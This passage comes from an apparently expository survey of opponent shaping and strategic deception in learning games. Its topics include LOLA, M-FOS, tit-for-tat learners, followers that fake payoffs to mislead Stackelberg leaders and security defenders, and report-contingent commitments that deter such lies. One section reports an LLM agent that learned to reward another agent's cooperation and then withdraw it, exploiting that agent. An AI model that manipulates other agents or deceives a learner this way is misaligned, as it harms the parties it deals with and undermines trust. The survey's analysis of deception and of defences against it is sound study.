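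Two shapers can get stuck. If both firms use LOLA with these numbers and each starts firmly on its own standard, neither moves, because each predicts that the other is about to give way, and both earn nothing for as long as this lasts. LOLA learners do better in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where they learn something close to tit-for-tat when playing each other, as *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) recounts.

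LOLA has to know or estimate how its opponent learns, and it looks only one step ahead. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, does not need an explicit model of the opponent's learning. An inner program plays the game, and an outer program adjusts it between episodes while the opponents update in their own way. The outer program's reward is the total over many episodes, so it can learn to accept losses now in order to influence what the opponent learns and gain more later. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising behaviour in AI systems, describes both LOLA and M-FOS as cases of small learning programs rediscovering known strategies.

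In simple games, M-FOS still reads the opponent's strategy directly, which a real rival would hardly allow. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by training a network to act as the learning rule. After each match, the network receives how often each combination of moves occurred, how often the opponent chose each action, and what the learner earned, then outputs changes to the learner's strategy. The network trains over "lifetimes" of 100 matches. In the first stage, 40% of these are against copies of itself, 40% against an ordinary learner, and the rest against opponents that almost always make the same move. Lee and colleagues then add six rounds of training against programs built to exploit the rule.

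They report that the rule came first in their tournaments, both in average normalised score and in play against itself. The self-play result is less surprising than it looks, because when the rule trains against a copy of itself, each copy gets credit for the average of the two payoffs, which directly rewards cooperation. The score against other methods is better evidence that a rule can shape opponents from its own experience alone.

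### Shaping between language models

Language-model agents may also keep learning from their dealings with each other. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested whether one could shape another, using two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model released in 2024. The agents played episodes of 20 rounds. The ordinary learner updated after every episode, whereas the shaper updated only after five. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of past outcomes, which let it see how the opponent was changing. Average payoffs per round after training were:

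| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In Chicken, each player does best by driving straight while the other swerves, and both lose badly if neither swerves. In the Stag Hunt, both do best by hunting a stag together, but either can hunt a hare alone for a smaller reward. Two ordinary learners settled for hares in 90% of runs, while a shaper got them to hunt the stag every time.

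The result was much worse in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The shaper began by cooperating a lot, cut back sharply, held steady at a level that kept its opponent cooperating, and then slowly withdrew most of its remaining cooperation. The opponent earned 0.10 per round when it could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. In further runs, opponents that started out less cooperative did slightly better than more cooperative ones, but the difference was only between 0.07 and 0.01 per round. The shaper spent longer encouraging the less cooperative opponents before it exploited them. Giving an agent the extra information without the slower updates did not produce the effect.

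An exponential-weights learner would not have suffered that loss in the long run, because its guarantee keeps its average payoff close to 1 or above. It cannot cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it is much harder to exploit there. In other games, an opponent can exploit it by varying its own behaviour over time. How far the findings extend to larger models is unknown. The agents could only choose between two actions, and they could not talk. Talking would give a shaper more ways to influence its opponent, and would give the opponent more information about the shaper.

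### Is shaping itself manipulation?

A natural objection to shaping is that it is manipulation, since a shaper picks its moves for their effect on another player's learning. Garcia Segura and colleagues acknowledge that the technique that improves outcomes in the Stag Hunt can also be used to exploit others.

A player facing a learner cannot avoid influencing it. Even a player that ignores the effect of its moves teaches its opponent something, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma two ordinary learners teach each other to defect. Influence is deception only if it creates a false belief. Tit-for-tat teaches the other player that cooperation will be returned, and this stays true throughout the game. The LOLA firm in the standards game teaches its rival that it will build on A, and it does. The language-model shaper in the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, deceives its opponent by rewarding cooperation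 until the opponent learns to cooperate, then withdrawing the reward.

A sensible test is whether the other player would still want to behave as it has learned to if it knew the shaper's whole plan. The tit-for-tat player and the LOLA firm pass, and the fading cooperator fails. The result can still be unfair when the test is passed. In the standards game, what the second firm learns is true, but it gets 1 instead of the 3 it would otherwise have got.

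The objection does have force against training a shaper only on its own payoff. The same algorithm learned to cooperate in the stag hunt and to exploit its opponent in a different game. Changing the shaper's reward helps, but it takes some care. When Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation until it was the shaper's best outcome, both agents cooperated, and the opponent got 2.86 instead of 1. When they rewarded the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, the game's equilibrium moved to one in which the shaper cooperates and its opponent defects. A shaper with this reward accepts being exploited because that still gives a higher total than mutual defection.

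### Learning tit-for-tat

A learner that aims for a high total therefore needs a way to deter partners from exploiting it. Earlier work had adapted tit-for-tat to more complex games. According to *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), Lerer and Peysakhovich's programs learned a cooperative and a defecting way of playing, and switched between them in response to the other player. Those programs learned before they met their opponents. In *Towards cooperation in learning games* (2020), Clifton and Riché wanted a rule for players that learn while they play, when a bad move might be a betrayal or a beginner's mistake.

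Clifton and Riché's method, *learning tit-for-tat*, starts from a *welfare function*, a formula that scores how good each pair of payoffs is for the players jointly. They use the sum of the payoffs. The learner trains one strategy to maximise that sum and another to minimise the other player's payoff. It also keeps two models of the other player. The first assumes that the other player is also learning to maximise the sum, and the second is flexible enough to fit almost any behaviour. After each episode of 20 rounds, the learner checks whether the cooperative model fits the other player's recent moves about as well as the flexible one. If the cooperative model fits clearly worse, the learner punishes the other player for one episode. It announces the punishment so that another learner of the same kind does not mistake it for a betrayal.

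Clifton and Riché tested this in a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation pays −1 each and mutual defection −2, while a lone defector gets 0 and its victim −3. When two learners used the rule, each reached −1. They then built an exploiter that runs a copy of the test on itself and behaves selfishly whenever it expects to go unpunished. The exploiter also eventually cooperated. A learner using the rule kept punishing an ordinary selfish learner, which left both players with low payoffs.

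Results over the first 4,000 rounds were less clear-cut and depended on how much evidence the learner required before it punished. Two strict learners, which punished on fairly weak evidence, averaged −1.28 and −1.20 because they kept punishing each other by mistake. Two tolerant learners averaged −1.11 each. An exploiter designed to face a tolerant learner got −0.98 against one and left it with −1.41, but got −1.81 against a strict learner. Clifton and Riché treated the choice of settings as a game between two designers. In its only equilibrium, the first designer mostly picks the tolerant test and the second uses an exploiter 12% of the time, for average payoffs of −1.23 and −1.08. So a patient exploiter can still gain at its victim's expense in a short relationship.

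The rule's other requirements are harder to meet. The players must agree on a welfare function and on which learning methods count as cooperative, and they must know each other's payoffs. In the standards game, the sum of payoffs does not settle the choice between A and B. Clifton and Riché acknowledge that players would have a reason to misstate their payoffs, since this could shift the joint plan in their favour. Their test would not catch this, because it checks whether a player is following the plan and assumes the payoffs behind the plan are correct.

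To hedge between these rules, Powers and colleagues suggest that a learner should aim to do as well as possible against the kinds of opponent it most expects to meet. It should also have a fallback that secures its maximin value if it has guessed wrong, and a way to coordinate with copies of itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means cooperating long enough to see whether the other player reciprocates, and defecting if not.

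### Three players and the choice of a partner

With three players, a learner also has to decide whom to cooperate with. In the lemonade stand game, which Mahesh and colleagues use as their main example of coopetition, three sellers each choose one of twelve positions around a circular island. Each seller's payoff is the sum of its distances from the other two. The sellers choose simultaneously in each round and cannot talk. The seller with the highest total payoff after the last round wins.

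If the sellers space themselves evenly, each is four steps from both of the others and earns 8. Two of them can do better by standing opposite each other, six steps apart. The third seller then earns 6 wherever it stands, because its distances to the two partners always add up to 6. The partners together earn 18, an average of 9 each.

The third seller, the outsider, cannot help itself directly, but it controls how the two partners split their gains. If it stands one step from the first partner, that partner earns 7 and the second earns 11. The first partner still earns more than the outsider, but it is losing the contest to its ally. If the first partner then moves to the spot opposite the outsider, it still earns 7, while its ally drops from 11 to 6 and the outsider rises from 6 to 11. The outsider then has good reason to keep the new arrangement. A seller that never switches partners can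 end up helping its partner win, but one that switches at every setback will find it hard to keep a partner, since the others cannot learn to rely on it. Mahesh and colleagues see the same problem in industrial format wars, where firms have to judge when to change camps. They show that a player who can also slightly alter the others' payoffs can win by siding with each rival in turn.

When to switch also depends on the seller's goal. A seller that only wants to earn as much as possible has no reason to mind earning 7 while its partner earns 11, unless it expects to earn more than 7 with someone else. A seller that wants to finish first has to watch its partner's total as closely as its own.

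Regret is of little use as a guide here. When two sellers are opposite each other, the third earns 6 from every position on the island, so its regret is zero in every such round. These payoffs would give an exponential-weights learner no basis for favoring one position over another, even though the right choice might win it a partner.

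## How a player misleads a learner by faking its preferences

A learner that minimises regret can manage without knowing what the other players want. A leader cannot, because its best commitment depends on how the follower will respond. If the first firm in the standards game does not know the second firm's payoffs, it can experiment. It commits to A with some probability, watches the response, tries another probability, and carries on until it can predict what the second firm will do. It then settles on the commitment that suits it best. This works with an honest follower, but not with the deceiver described earlier, which chooses B every time:

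| First firm's chance of choosing A | Honest response (expected payoff) | Deceiver's response (expected payoff) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | B (1.5) | B (1.5) |
| 0.7 | B (0.9) | B (0.9) |
| 0.8 | A (0.8) | B (0.6) |
| 1 | A (1) | B (0) |

The first firm then commits to B. The second firm loses 1.2 over the four trials by lying, but it gets 3 instead of 1 in every later round.

Later play doesn't expose the lie. Once the first firm has committed to B, the second firm's true best response is B, so it makes the same moves as a firm that really has no use for A. The first firm could try A again, but the second firm would still respond with B, lowering its own payoff by 1.

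Methods for learning a commitment usually rule out such deception by assumption. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025), for example, assumes that each follower is myopic, meaning that it maximises its payoff in the current round and ignores the effect on later ones. One earlier method allows the follower to look ahead but, as *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) points out, requires the follower to care less about the future than the leader does.

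Patience matters because the lie reduces the follower's earnings now and raises them later. Suppose each round is worth 10% less to the follower than the one before, and the leader insists on A for *n* rounds before giving up. If the follower holds out, it earns nothing for *n* rounds and 3 per round afterwards. If it gives in at once, it earns 1 per round throughout. Holding out is better only if 3 × 0.9ⁿ is greater than 1, which means up to 10 rounds. If each round is worth only 1% less than the last, the limit rises to 109 rounds. A leader that insisted for longer could outlast the deceiver, but it would lose 1 per round whenever it faced a follower that really had no use for A. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* presents a "No Learning Theorem", which states that a leader cannot always learn a fully strategic follower's payoffs and exploit what it has learned.

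### Imitating another type

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) models this attack formally. The follower has one of a finite list of types. The leader knows the list and how likely each type is, but not which one it faces. The follower picks a type from the list, answers every trial as that type would, and continues to do so after the leader has committed to a strategy. Learning then has the same result as if the follower had simply reported that type. Finding the best lie is easy, because the follower can work out how the leader would respond to each type on the list and choose the one that benefits it most.

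In the main example, a ranger patrols one of two areas and a poacher attacks one. The ranger gets about 1 for catching the poacher and −1 for missing him, and the poacher gets −1 if caught. When black-market prices favour the first area, a successful attack is worth 3 to the poacher there and 1/3 in the second area. A ranger who knows this patrols the first area three-quarters of the time, so the poacher earns 0 on average and the ranger 0.5. At other times, a successful attack in either area is worth 1 to the poacher, and the ranger does best to split the time equally. A poacher who really values the first area at 3 can act as if he valued both at 1. The ranger then patrols the first area only half the time, and by attacking there the poacher earns 1 on average while the ranger gets 0.

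Learning can leave a leader worse off than not learning. Suppose a leader gets 1 if both players choose their first action, a tiny amount if both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. Half the followers always prefer their own first action and half their second, but both types would much rather the leader chose its second. A leader that trusts what it learns will match each follower's apparent preference. Followers who prefer their first action therefore pretend to prefer their second, and the leader gets the tiny amount every time. It would have averaged 0.5 if it had ignored the followers and always chosen its first action.

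Sometimes the lie helps both players. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Clifton and Riché used, mutual cooperation pays each player −1 and mutual defection pays each −2. A leader who knows these payoffs expects the follower to defect, and defects too. If the follower pretends to like mutual cooperation, the leader may cooperate, and both can get −1. Gan, Xu and colleagues have the follower claim that mutual cooperation is worth 1 to it, but this claim is too high if the leader can randomise. The leader would then cooperate only half the time, which is just enough to keep such a follower cooperating, and the follower's real payoff would be −2 again. A claim just above 0 works better, because the leader then has to cooperate nearly all the time. To avoid giving itself away, the follower must keep cooperating even when defecting would pay more in the current round, a continuing sacrifice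 that the second firm in the standards game does not have to make.

The leader's problem is computationally much harder than the follower's. A leader can quickly find its best commitment against each type separately if followers are honest, but if they may lie, it has to choose its responses to all possible reports together, because a generous response to one type may lead other types to pretend to be that type. Gan, Xu and colleagues prove that, with *k* types, no efficient algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/*k* of the best achievable payoff, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This holds even if the follower has only three actions. The problem becomes manageable when the number of types is small and fixed.

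These are worst-case results, and the average losses in their simulations were much smaller. In randomly generated games, a leader that naively trusted a deceitful follower usually earned nearly as much as it would have with an honest one. The losses grew with the number of types and were largest when the players' interests were about halfway between unrelated and opposed. Gan, Xu and colleagues suggest that harmful and helpful lies tend to cancel out when payoffs are random. These averages offer little reassurance when a game has a known conflict, as the standards game does.

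### Why a defender can end up learning nothing

In a security game, a defender divides its guards among several targets, and an attacker observes the pattern before choosing where to strike. Los Angeles airport and the US Coast Guard, among others, have used scheduling systems based on such games. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows that a defender who learns from a deceptive attacker normally ends up with its maximin strategy, which it could have computed from its own payoffs without learning anything.

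They illustrate this with a game in which a defender has one guard for two targets. A successful attack gives the attacker 3 at the first target or 1 at the second, and the defender loses 1 either way. A failed attack gives both players 0. If the attacker is honest, the defender guards the first target three-quarters of the time. Both targets are then worth 0.75 to the attacker, and the defender loses 0.25 on average. If the attacker pretends that the first target is also worth 1, the defender guards each target half the time. The attacker then strikes the first target and gets 1.5 on average, while the defender loses 0.5, both twice as much as when the attacker is honest.

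The faked type makes the game look zero-sum, since the attacker appears to gain exactly what the defender loses. The proof that this is the best lie requires that extra protection at a target always helps the defender there and hurts the attacker. Whatever type the attacker fakes, the defender must expect at least its maximin value, because otherwise it would play its maximin strategy instead. The target the attacker strikes must therefore have at least enough protection to give the defender that value. But there is a maximin strategy that gives every target only this much protection, so no lie can make the target struck less protected than it is under this strategy. The attacker does best to induce this strategy and then strike wherever it really gains most. Pretending that the game is zero-sum usually works, because a maximin strategy is the defender's best commitment in a zero-sum game.

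If the maximin strategy protects every target partly but none fully, every optimal lie leads the defender to play it. Ruling out some attacker types in advance doesn't help the defender as long as it still considers the zero-sum type possible, and that type is hard to rule out in a security game.

In simulations with 100 randomly generated types, 50 targets and 10 guards, a defender that ignored manipulation lost very little. When Gan, Guo and colleagues added the zero-sum type, the same defender did far worse than one that had planned its response to every report in advance. Their analysis leaves out what both sides gain or lose during the learning phase, which is reasonable if the phase is short. It also assumes that the attacker always behaves like the type it is faking, so the defender cannot tell it from an honest attacker of that type.

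### When the follower can fake any payoffs

Coopetitive games are different because an outcome that is good for the deceiver may also be fairly good for the leader. In the standards game, the lie leaves the first firm with 1, which is above its maximin value of 0.75. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, worked out how far a lie can go in any game with finitely many actions if the follower may fake any payoffs at all. Let *x* be the leader's strategy, *j* the follower's action, $u_L$ and $u_F$ their true payoffs, and *M* the leader's maximin value. The follower can bring about the outcome (*x*, *j*) if and only if

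$$u_L(x,j)\geq M$$

The condition is necessary because a leader offered less than *M* would play its maximin strategy instead. It is also sufficient. If the follower answers *x* with *j* and every other commitment with whatever hurts the leader most, the leader cannot do better than *x*. These answers may not fit any set of payoffs, which could reveal the deception, but Birmpas and colleagues show how to construct payoffs that have the same effect. Under these payoffs, the follower appears to want *j* only when *j* would give the leader no more than the leader gets at (*x*, *j*). Elsewhere, the follower appears to gain whatever the leader loses.

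To find the best lie, the follower takes each of its actions *j* in turn and solves

$$\max_x\;u_F(x,j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad u_L(x,j)\geq M$$

It then picks the action with the highest result. Each of these problems is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. In the standards game, where the first firm chooses A with probability *p*, there are two:

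| Second firm's action | First firm gets | Condition for a successful lie | Best result for the second firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3*p* | *p* at least 1/4 | 1, at *p* = 1 |
| B | 1 − *p* | *p* at most 1/4 | 3, at *p* = 0 |

The best lie leads the first firm to commit to B, as in the trials. The second firm could push the first firm's payoff as low as 0.75 by getting it to choose A a quarter of the time, but the second firm's own payoff would fall from 3 to 2.25. The second firm only has to claim that its payoff is 1 for B and 0 for A, whatever the first firm does.

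In other games, the deceiver benefits from forcing as large a concession as it can from the leader. Birmpas and colleagues describe a leader that gets 1 if both players choose their first action and nothing otherwise. The follower's second action is a safe option that pays, say, 0.1 whatever the leader does. Its first action pays 1, but only if the leader chooses its second. The leader can tempt an honest follower away from the safe option by choosing its own second action 10% of the time, so the leader gets 0.9 and the follower 0.1. If the follower claims that the safe option is worth 0.99, the leader has to choose its second action 99% of the time, so the leader gets 0.01 and the follower 0.99. The smaller the true value of the safe option, the larger the factor by which the follower can multiply its payoff by lying.

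### Pretending to make mistakes

So far, the leader has learned once and then committed, but many defenders keep learning. *The Art of Manipulation* (Nguyen and Sinha, 2022) studies attackers who exploit this. At each step, the defender fits a statistical model to all the attacks so far, then chooses the patrol that would do best if the model were right. The models assume that attackers make mistakes. In the simplest, called *quantal response*, the attacker strikes better targets more often but sometimes chooses worse ones. The real attacker makes no such mistakes and plans up to 50 attacks per step over the whole period. It accepts some poor attacks early on because they distort the model and weaken later patrols.

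Nguyen and Sinha ran 60 random games with different degrees of conflict. These are the attacker's average payoffs in the games with 12 targets and four steps, when it planned its attacks on the assumption that the defender used quantal response:

| Situation | Attacker's average payoff |
|---|---|
| No manipulation | 0.03 |
| Defender uses quantal response | 1.03 |
| Defender uses SUQR, a more complex model | 0.41 |
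| Defender uses SHARP, the most complex of the three | 0.20 |

The defender lost significantly whether or not the attacker had guessed its model correctly. But when the attacker assumed the most complex model and the defender used the simplest, the attacker did worse in the 12-target games than if it had not manipulated at all. The attacker also gained less per step over eight steps than over four, since late attacks have less time to influence the defender and the early sacrifices still reduce the attacker's gains.

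The comparison probably overstates the effect of manipulation. Without manipulation, both sides play the standard equilibrium for known payoffs, so the defender does not rely on a fitted model. Some of the attacker's gain may come from the defender using a model that fits a rational attacker badly. A fairer baseline would pit an honest attacker against the same learning defender.

### Lying to one's own agent

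A player who uses software to play on its behalf can fake its preferences by giving the software false ones to act on. An advertiser, for example, may tell a bidding program what a click is worth and let it bid. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, asked whether users should tell such programs the truth. In their model, each user enters its payoffs once, the agents play each other using regret-minimising rules, and the users receive their true payoffs from the result. Honesty may not be the best choice, even though the agent tries to maximise whatever its user entered, because the agent takes the other side's behaviour as given, while its user can foresee that the other agent will adapt.

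In the standards game, the first firm could tell its agent that A pays 3 whatever the second firm does. The agent would soon play A almost all the time, the second firm's agent would learn to match it, and the first firm would get 3. This amounts to committing to A. If the second firm told its agent the same about B, the two agents would never settle on a common standard, and both firms would earn almost nothing.

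Kolumbus and Nisan find a similar trap in a market where two firms use learning agents to choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. With production costs of 1/2 per unit and a price of 1 minus total output, two honest firms earn 1/36 each. If one tells its agent that its costs are only 3/8, the agent produces more and the other firm's agent learns to produce less. The liar's profit rises to 1/32 and its rival's falls to 1/64. But the rival can lie too, and when neither firm can gain by changing its claim, both claim costs of 2/5 and earn only 1/50 each, while buyers benefit from the lower price.

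The effect of lying depends on the game. In one of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, a player has an action that is always best, but would do better if it could commit to the other one. Lying to its agent raises its payoff from 2 to nearly 3.5. If the other player also lies, they end up with about 3 and 4, both more than they would get by being honest. In two-action games like matching pennies, each player can usually gain by lying alone, but when both choose their best lies, they get exactly what they would have got by telling the truth.

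This kind of deception is hard for a learner to spot because the opposing agent really is pursuing the payoffs it has been given. It will never revert to behaviour that fits its user's true preferences.

### What the deceiver must know

The deceiver needs to know the leader's payoffs fairly well. Suppose the first firm would actually lose 1 by matching on B, perhaps because it would have to pay for a licence. If the second firm does not know this and answers every trial with B, the first firm will still commit to A, because a mismatch gives it 0. The second firm must then choose between earning nothing and matching on A to earn 1. Birmpas and colleagues' test gives the same result, because the first firm's maximin value is now 0 and no lie can make it accept −1. The second firm therefore does best to be honest.

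If the leader has a fixed list of possible types, the deceiver also has to know what is on it, because answers that fit none of them would look suspicious. The deceiver does not need to know which trials the leader will run. If it answers all of them as the faked type would, any sound learning method will lead to the same false conclusion. It also has to know that the leader will act on what it learns, since a leader that has already committed to a different response to each report can make the same lie unprofitable.

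Deceiving a leader that keeps updating its estimates requires more detailed knowledge, as the attackers who guessed the wrong model found. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) gives the follower full knowledge of the leader's learning rule but limits how much it can distort what the leader observes. The follower's secret is a number that affects both players' costs. The paper proves a minimum regret that such a follower can impose on a broad class of learning rules. If the follower is close to rational, a simple rule keeps the leader's regret to the same order of magnitude as this minimum, so more elaborate rules could improve on it only a little. In one example, manipulation reduces the leader's regret because the follower's distortion happens to partly correct an existing bias in the leader's estimates.

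## Committing in advance to an answer for every report

A follower that fakes its preferences relies on the leader trusting what it learns. The leader can counter this by announcing, before the first trial, which strategy it will play after each possible report. This *report-contingent commitment* lets the leader determine in advance what the follower would gain or lose from each false report.

Suppose the first firm in the standards game knows that second firms come in two types. A flexible firm earns the usual 1 from a match on A and 3 from a match on B. A B-only firm also earns 3 from a match on B but cannot build on A. If the first firm believes every report, flexible firms claim to be B-only too, everyone matches on B, and the first firm earns 1.

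### Making the lie unprofitable

The first firm could instead announce that it will play A against any firm that reports being flexible, and play A with probability *a* against any firm that reports "B only". A flexible firm that lies has to keep choosing B to appear B-only. It then matches with probability 1 − *a* and earns 3(1 − *a*), while the truth would earn it 1. Lying gains it nothing if 3(1 − *a*) is no more than 1, so *a* must be at least 2/3. The first firm earns 1 − *a* from each genuine B-only firm, so it chooses the lowest *a* that prevents lying from being profitable, which is 2/3.

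If a share *q* of second firms are genuinely B-only, the first firm's average payoff is

$$3(1-q)+\frac{q}{3}=3-\frac{8q}{3}$$

This comes to 2.2 when *q* is 0.3 and is greater than 1 when *q* is below 3/4. If B-only firms are more common than that, the first firm does better to build on B for everyone and put up with the lies.

The table compares the possible rules when *q* is 0.3. The last row shows what would happen if nobody ever lied.

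| First firm's rule | First firm's average | Flexible firm gets | B-only firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe every report | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Always play A | 2.1 | 1 | 0 |
| A after "flexible", A two-thirds of the time after "B only" | 2.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Believe every report, all firms honest | 2.4 | 1 | 3 |

The B-only firms get 1 instead of 3 even though they told the truth, because their products now match the first firm's only a third of the time. The first firm also loses, since it gets 1/3 from each of them instead of 1. Flexible firms lose only what they would have gained by lying.

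Most of the first firm's gain comes from committing in advance rather than from using the reports. It would average 2.1 by always playing A, and using the reports adds only 0.1. They add the most when *q* is 2/3, where always playing A and always playing B would each earn 1 and the two-thirds rule earns 1.22. Gan, Xu and colleagues prove that the best report-contingent commitment never earns the leader less than the best single strategy for all types, because a leader can always give the same answer to every report, and then nobody has a reason to lie.

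At exactly 2/3, a flexible firm earns the same by lying as by telling the truth. The first firm can break this tie by playing A 70% of the time after a "B only" report, which leaves a liar with 0.9 and lowers the first firm's average to 2.19. Gan, Xu and colleagues tested such safety margins in random games with leader payoffs between 0 and 1. A margin of 0.001 had no visible effect on the leader's payoff, while a margin of 0.01 reduced it by 2–3% and a margin of 0.1 by 21–39%.

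### Deterring a lie without hurting honest followers

The defender can deter some lies at a much smaller loss. In the game with one guard and two targets, the attacker pretended that the first target was worth only 1 to it, the same as the second. The defender then split its guard evenly between the targets, which doubled the attacker's payoff from 0.75 to 1.5.

Suppose the defender announces that, after a report of equal values, it will guard the first target 50% of the time and the second 49%. An attacker that values them equally now slightly prefers the second target. The liar must strike there too, or it will reveal its lie, but doing so earns it only 0.51, so it tells the truth instead. An honest attacker with equal values loses nothing, and the defender loses 0.01 against such an attacker.

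Much the same is true of the ranger and the poacher. If both types of poacher are equally common, a ranger who trusts reports averages 0. If the ranger instead patrols the first area slightly more than half the time after a report of equal values, poachers who send that report will attack the second area, where a poacher who prefers the first does badly. The ranger then averages about 0.25.

The difference comes from what the honest type wants. The attacker with equal values hardly cares which target it strikes, so the defender can send it to the one a liar likes least. A genuine B-only firm wants a match on B, just as the liar does, so the first firm cannot deny the liar that match without also denying it to the genuine firm.

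### Computing the best commitment

Gan, Guo and colleagues give a fast algorithm for security games with a finite list of attacker types. They measure a commitment by its *efficiency*. After shifting all payoffs to be non-negative, they divide what the defender earns when a type reports whatever suits it by what the defender would earn if that type were honest. The efficiency is the lowest of these ratios across all types. The defender's lowest payoff would be a poor measure, because no commitment lets the defender earn more than the maximin value against an attacker whose interests are truly opposed to the defender's, so believing every report would score as well as any other rule.

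To find out whether the defender can reach an efficiency of, say, 90%, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It computes what the defender would earn from each type if that type were honest, and ranks the types from the most to the least profitable.
2. Going down the list, it finds the least protection each target needs to meet two conditions. An attack there must leave the defender with 90% of the honest payoff for the current type, and no type higher on the list may gain by claiming to be this one and attacking there.
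3. It picks the target that the current type would like best under these minimums, and sets the protection so that this type attacks it.
4. If the finished list of answers reaches 90%, it tries a higher figure, and otherwise a lower one.

The second step can ignore types further down the list because, if one of them claims to be a more profitable type, the defender still gets 90% of a larger amount. In the finished commitment, no type gains by lying anyway. In the example with one guard, the procedure produces the even split with the attack steered to the second target, and the efficiency is almost 100%. Gan, Guo and colleagues report that the algorithm can handle 5,000 types and 500 targets in reasonable time.

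Efficiency and average payoff can favour different commitments. In the standards game, the two-thirds rule has an efficiency of 1/3, because the first firm gets 1/3 instead of 1 with a B-only firm. Believing every report also has an efficiency of 1/3, because the first firm gets 1 instead of 3 with a flexible firm. A third rule has an efficiency of 2/3. After a "flexible" report, the firms toss a coin and both build on the winning standard, and after a "B only" report, the first firm plays B two-thirds of the time. A flexible firm then gets 2 whether it lies or tells the truth. But at *q* = 0.3, the first firm averages only 1.6 with this rule. Efficiency also changes when a constant is added to every payoff. If the first firm's payoffs were all 1 higher, the two-thirds rule would have an efficiency of 2/3 and believing every report would have an efficiency of 1/2.

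The fast algorithm relies on the structure of security games. Deciding whether a given efficiency is achievable in a general leader–follower game is *NP-complete*, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every case. Gan, Xu and colleagues get around a similar obstacle for average payoffs by allowing the leader to randomise among several answers to the same report, as in the coin toss. If the leader also requires that no type gains by lying, it can find the best commitment with a linear program:

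$$\max\;\sum_{\theta}\pi_\theta\sum_j u_L(x_j^\theta,j)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j u_\theta(x_j^\theta,j)\ge\sum_j u_\theta(x_j^\beta,j)\quad\text{and}\quad u_\theta(x_j^\theta,j)\ge u_\theta(x_j^\theta,k)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the share of followers of type θ, and $u_\theta$ is that type's payoff. The vector $x_j^\theta$ lists how often the leader plays each of its actions after report θ while expecting response *j*. Under the first condition, type θ cannot gain by reporting any other type β. Under the second, *j* is at least as good for type θ as any other response *k*. In the standards game, the solution is the two-thirds rule when *q* is below 3/4 and B for everyone when *q* is above 3/4.

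Randomising can help a lot. In one of their examples, with three equally common types of poacher, a ranger who gives a single answer to each report averages at most 1/3. The ranger can average 2/3 by choosing at random, after one of the reports, which area to steer the poacher towards.

### An unknown or endless list of types

A leader often cannot list all the types it might meet. For security games, Gan, Guo and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb based on quantal response, a model in which players sometimes make mistakes. Under the defender's best commitment against a given type, several targets are usually equally attractive to that type. The rule picks one of these targets at random, with higher probability for those that are better for the defender, whereas the standard approach always steers the attacker to the one that is best for the defender. An honest attacker loses nothing from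 the randomness because it values these targets equally, but a liar may not get the particular target it lied in order to strike. The defender can compute its answer when a report arrives, without knowing what other types exist.

This makes lying less attractive but doesn't always stop it. In the example with one guard, an attacker that claims equal values would have to strike each target half the time. It would earn 1, less than the 1.5 it gets from a trusting defender but more than the 0.75 it gets by being honest.

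The experiments show a similar pattern. When Gan, Guo and colleagues always included the zero-sum type on the list, the best commitment came close to the honest payoff in some settings, and the rule of thumb usually performed better than trusting every report but worse than the best commitment. Gan, Xu and colleagues found that report-contingent commitments clearly beat the best single strategy in random general games. As they added more types, the performance of the best randomised commitment declined much more slowly than that of trusting every report.

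### When the defender may misread the report

So far, the defender has known exactly which type the attacker claimed to be. A defender that infers this from a few attacks may get it wrong. Park rangers, for instance, rarely find every snare that poachers lay.

Suppose the defender sums up the attacker's behaviour in one number, λ, which measures how reliably the attacker chooses better targets. When λ is zero, the attacker strikes at random, and as λ rises, the attacker makes fewer mistakes. The attacker decides which λ to imitate, up to some maximum, and the defender's estimate can be anywhere within δ of that value. The defender commits to a *defence function*, which assigns a strategy to every possible estimate.

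Although there are infinitely many estimates, the best defence function needs at most two strategies. The defender first finds the harshest strategy, the one that leaves the least to an attacker with the maximum λ. This attacker's payoff is a floor, because any attacker can get at least this much by behaving with the maximum λ. The defender then searches all pairs of a λ and a strategy for the one that is best for itself and still gives the attacker at least the floor. If the λ in this pair is λ*, the defender announces that it will play the pair's strategy whenever its estimate is at most λ* + δ, and the harshest strategy otherwise.

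The attacker imitates λ* because doing so is sure to avoid the harshest strategy. A higher λ would risk triggering that strategy, and a lower one would mean striking worse targets without facing a weaker defence. In an example with three targets and one guard, λ* is zero, so the attacker does best to strike completely at random.

The same function is optimal whatever else the defender knows about its errors. If the attacker imitates λ*, every possible estimate leads to the same strategy, so better information would change nothing. Any other defence function would also have to give the attacker at least the floor, so none could do better.

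The argument applies to an attacker that judges each λ by the worst estimate it could lead to. One that cared about its average payoff might instead imitate a λ slightly above λ* and accept a small risk of the harshest strategy. In simulations with cautious attackers, deception raised the attacker's payoff by 61% when the defender was unprepared, and the attacker's uncertainty about the estimate reduced its payoff by only about 4%. The defence function removed much of the attacker's advantage, and computing the function for 100 targets took 13 seconds.

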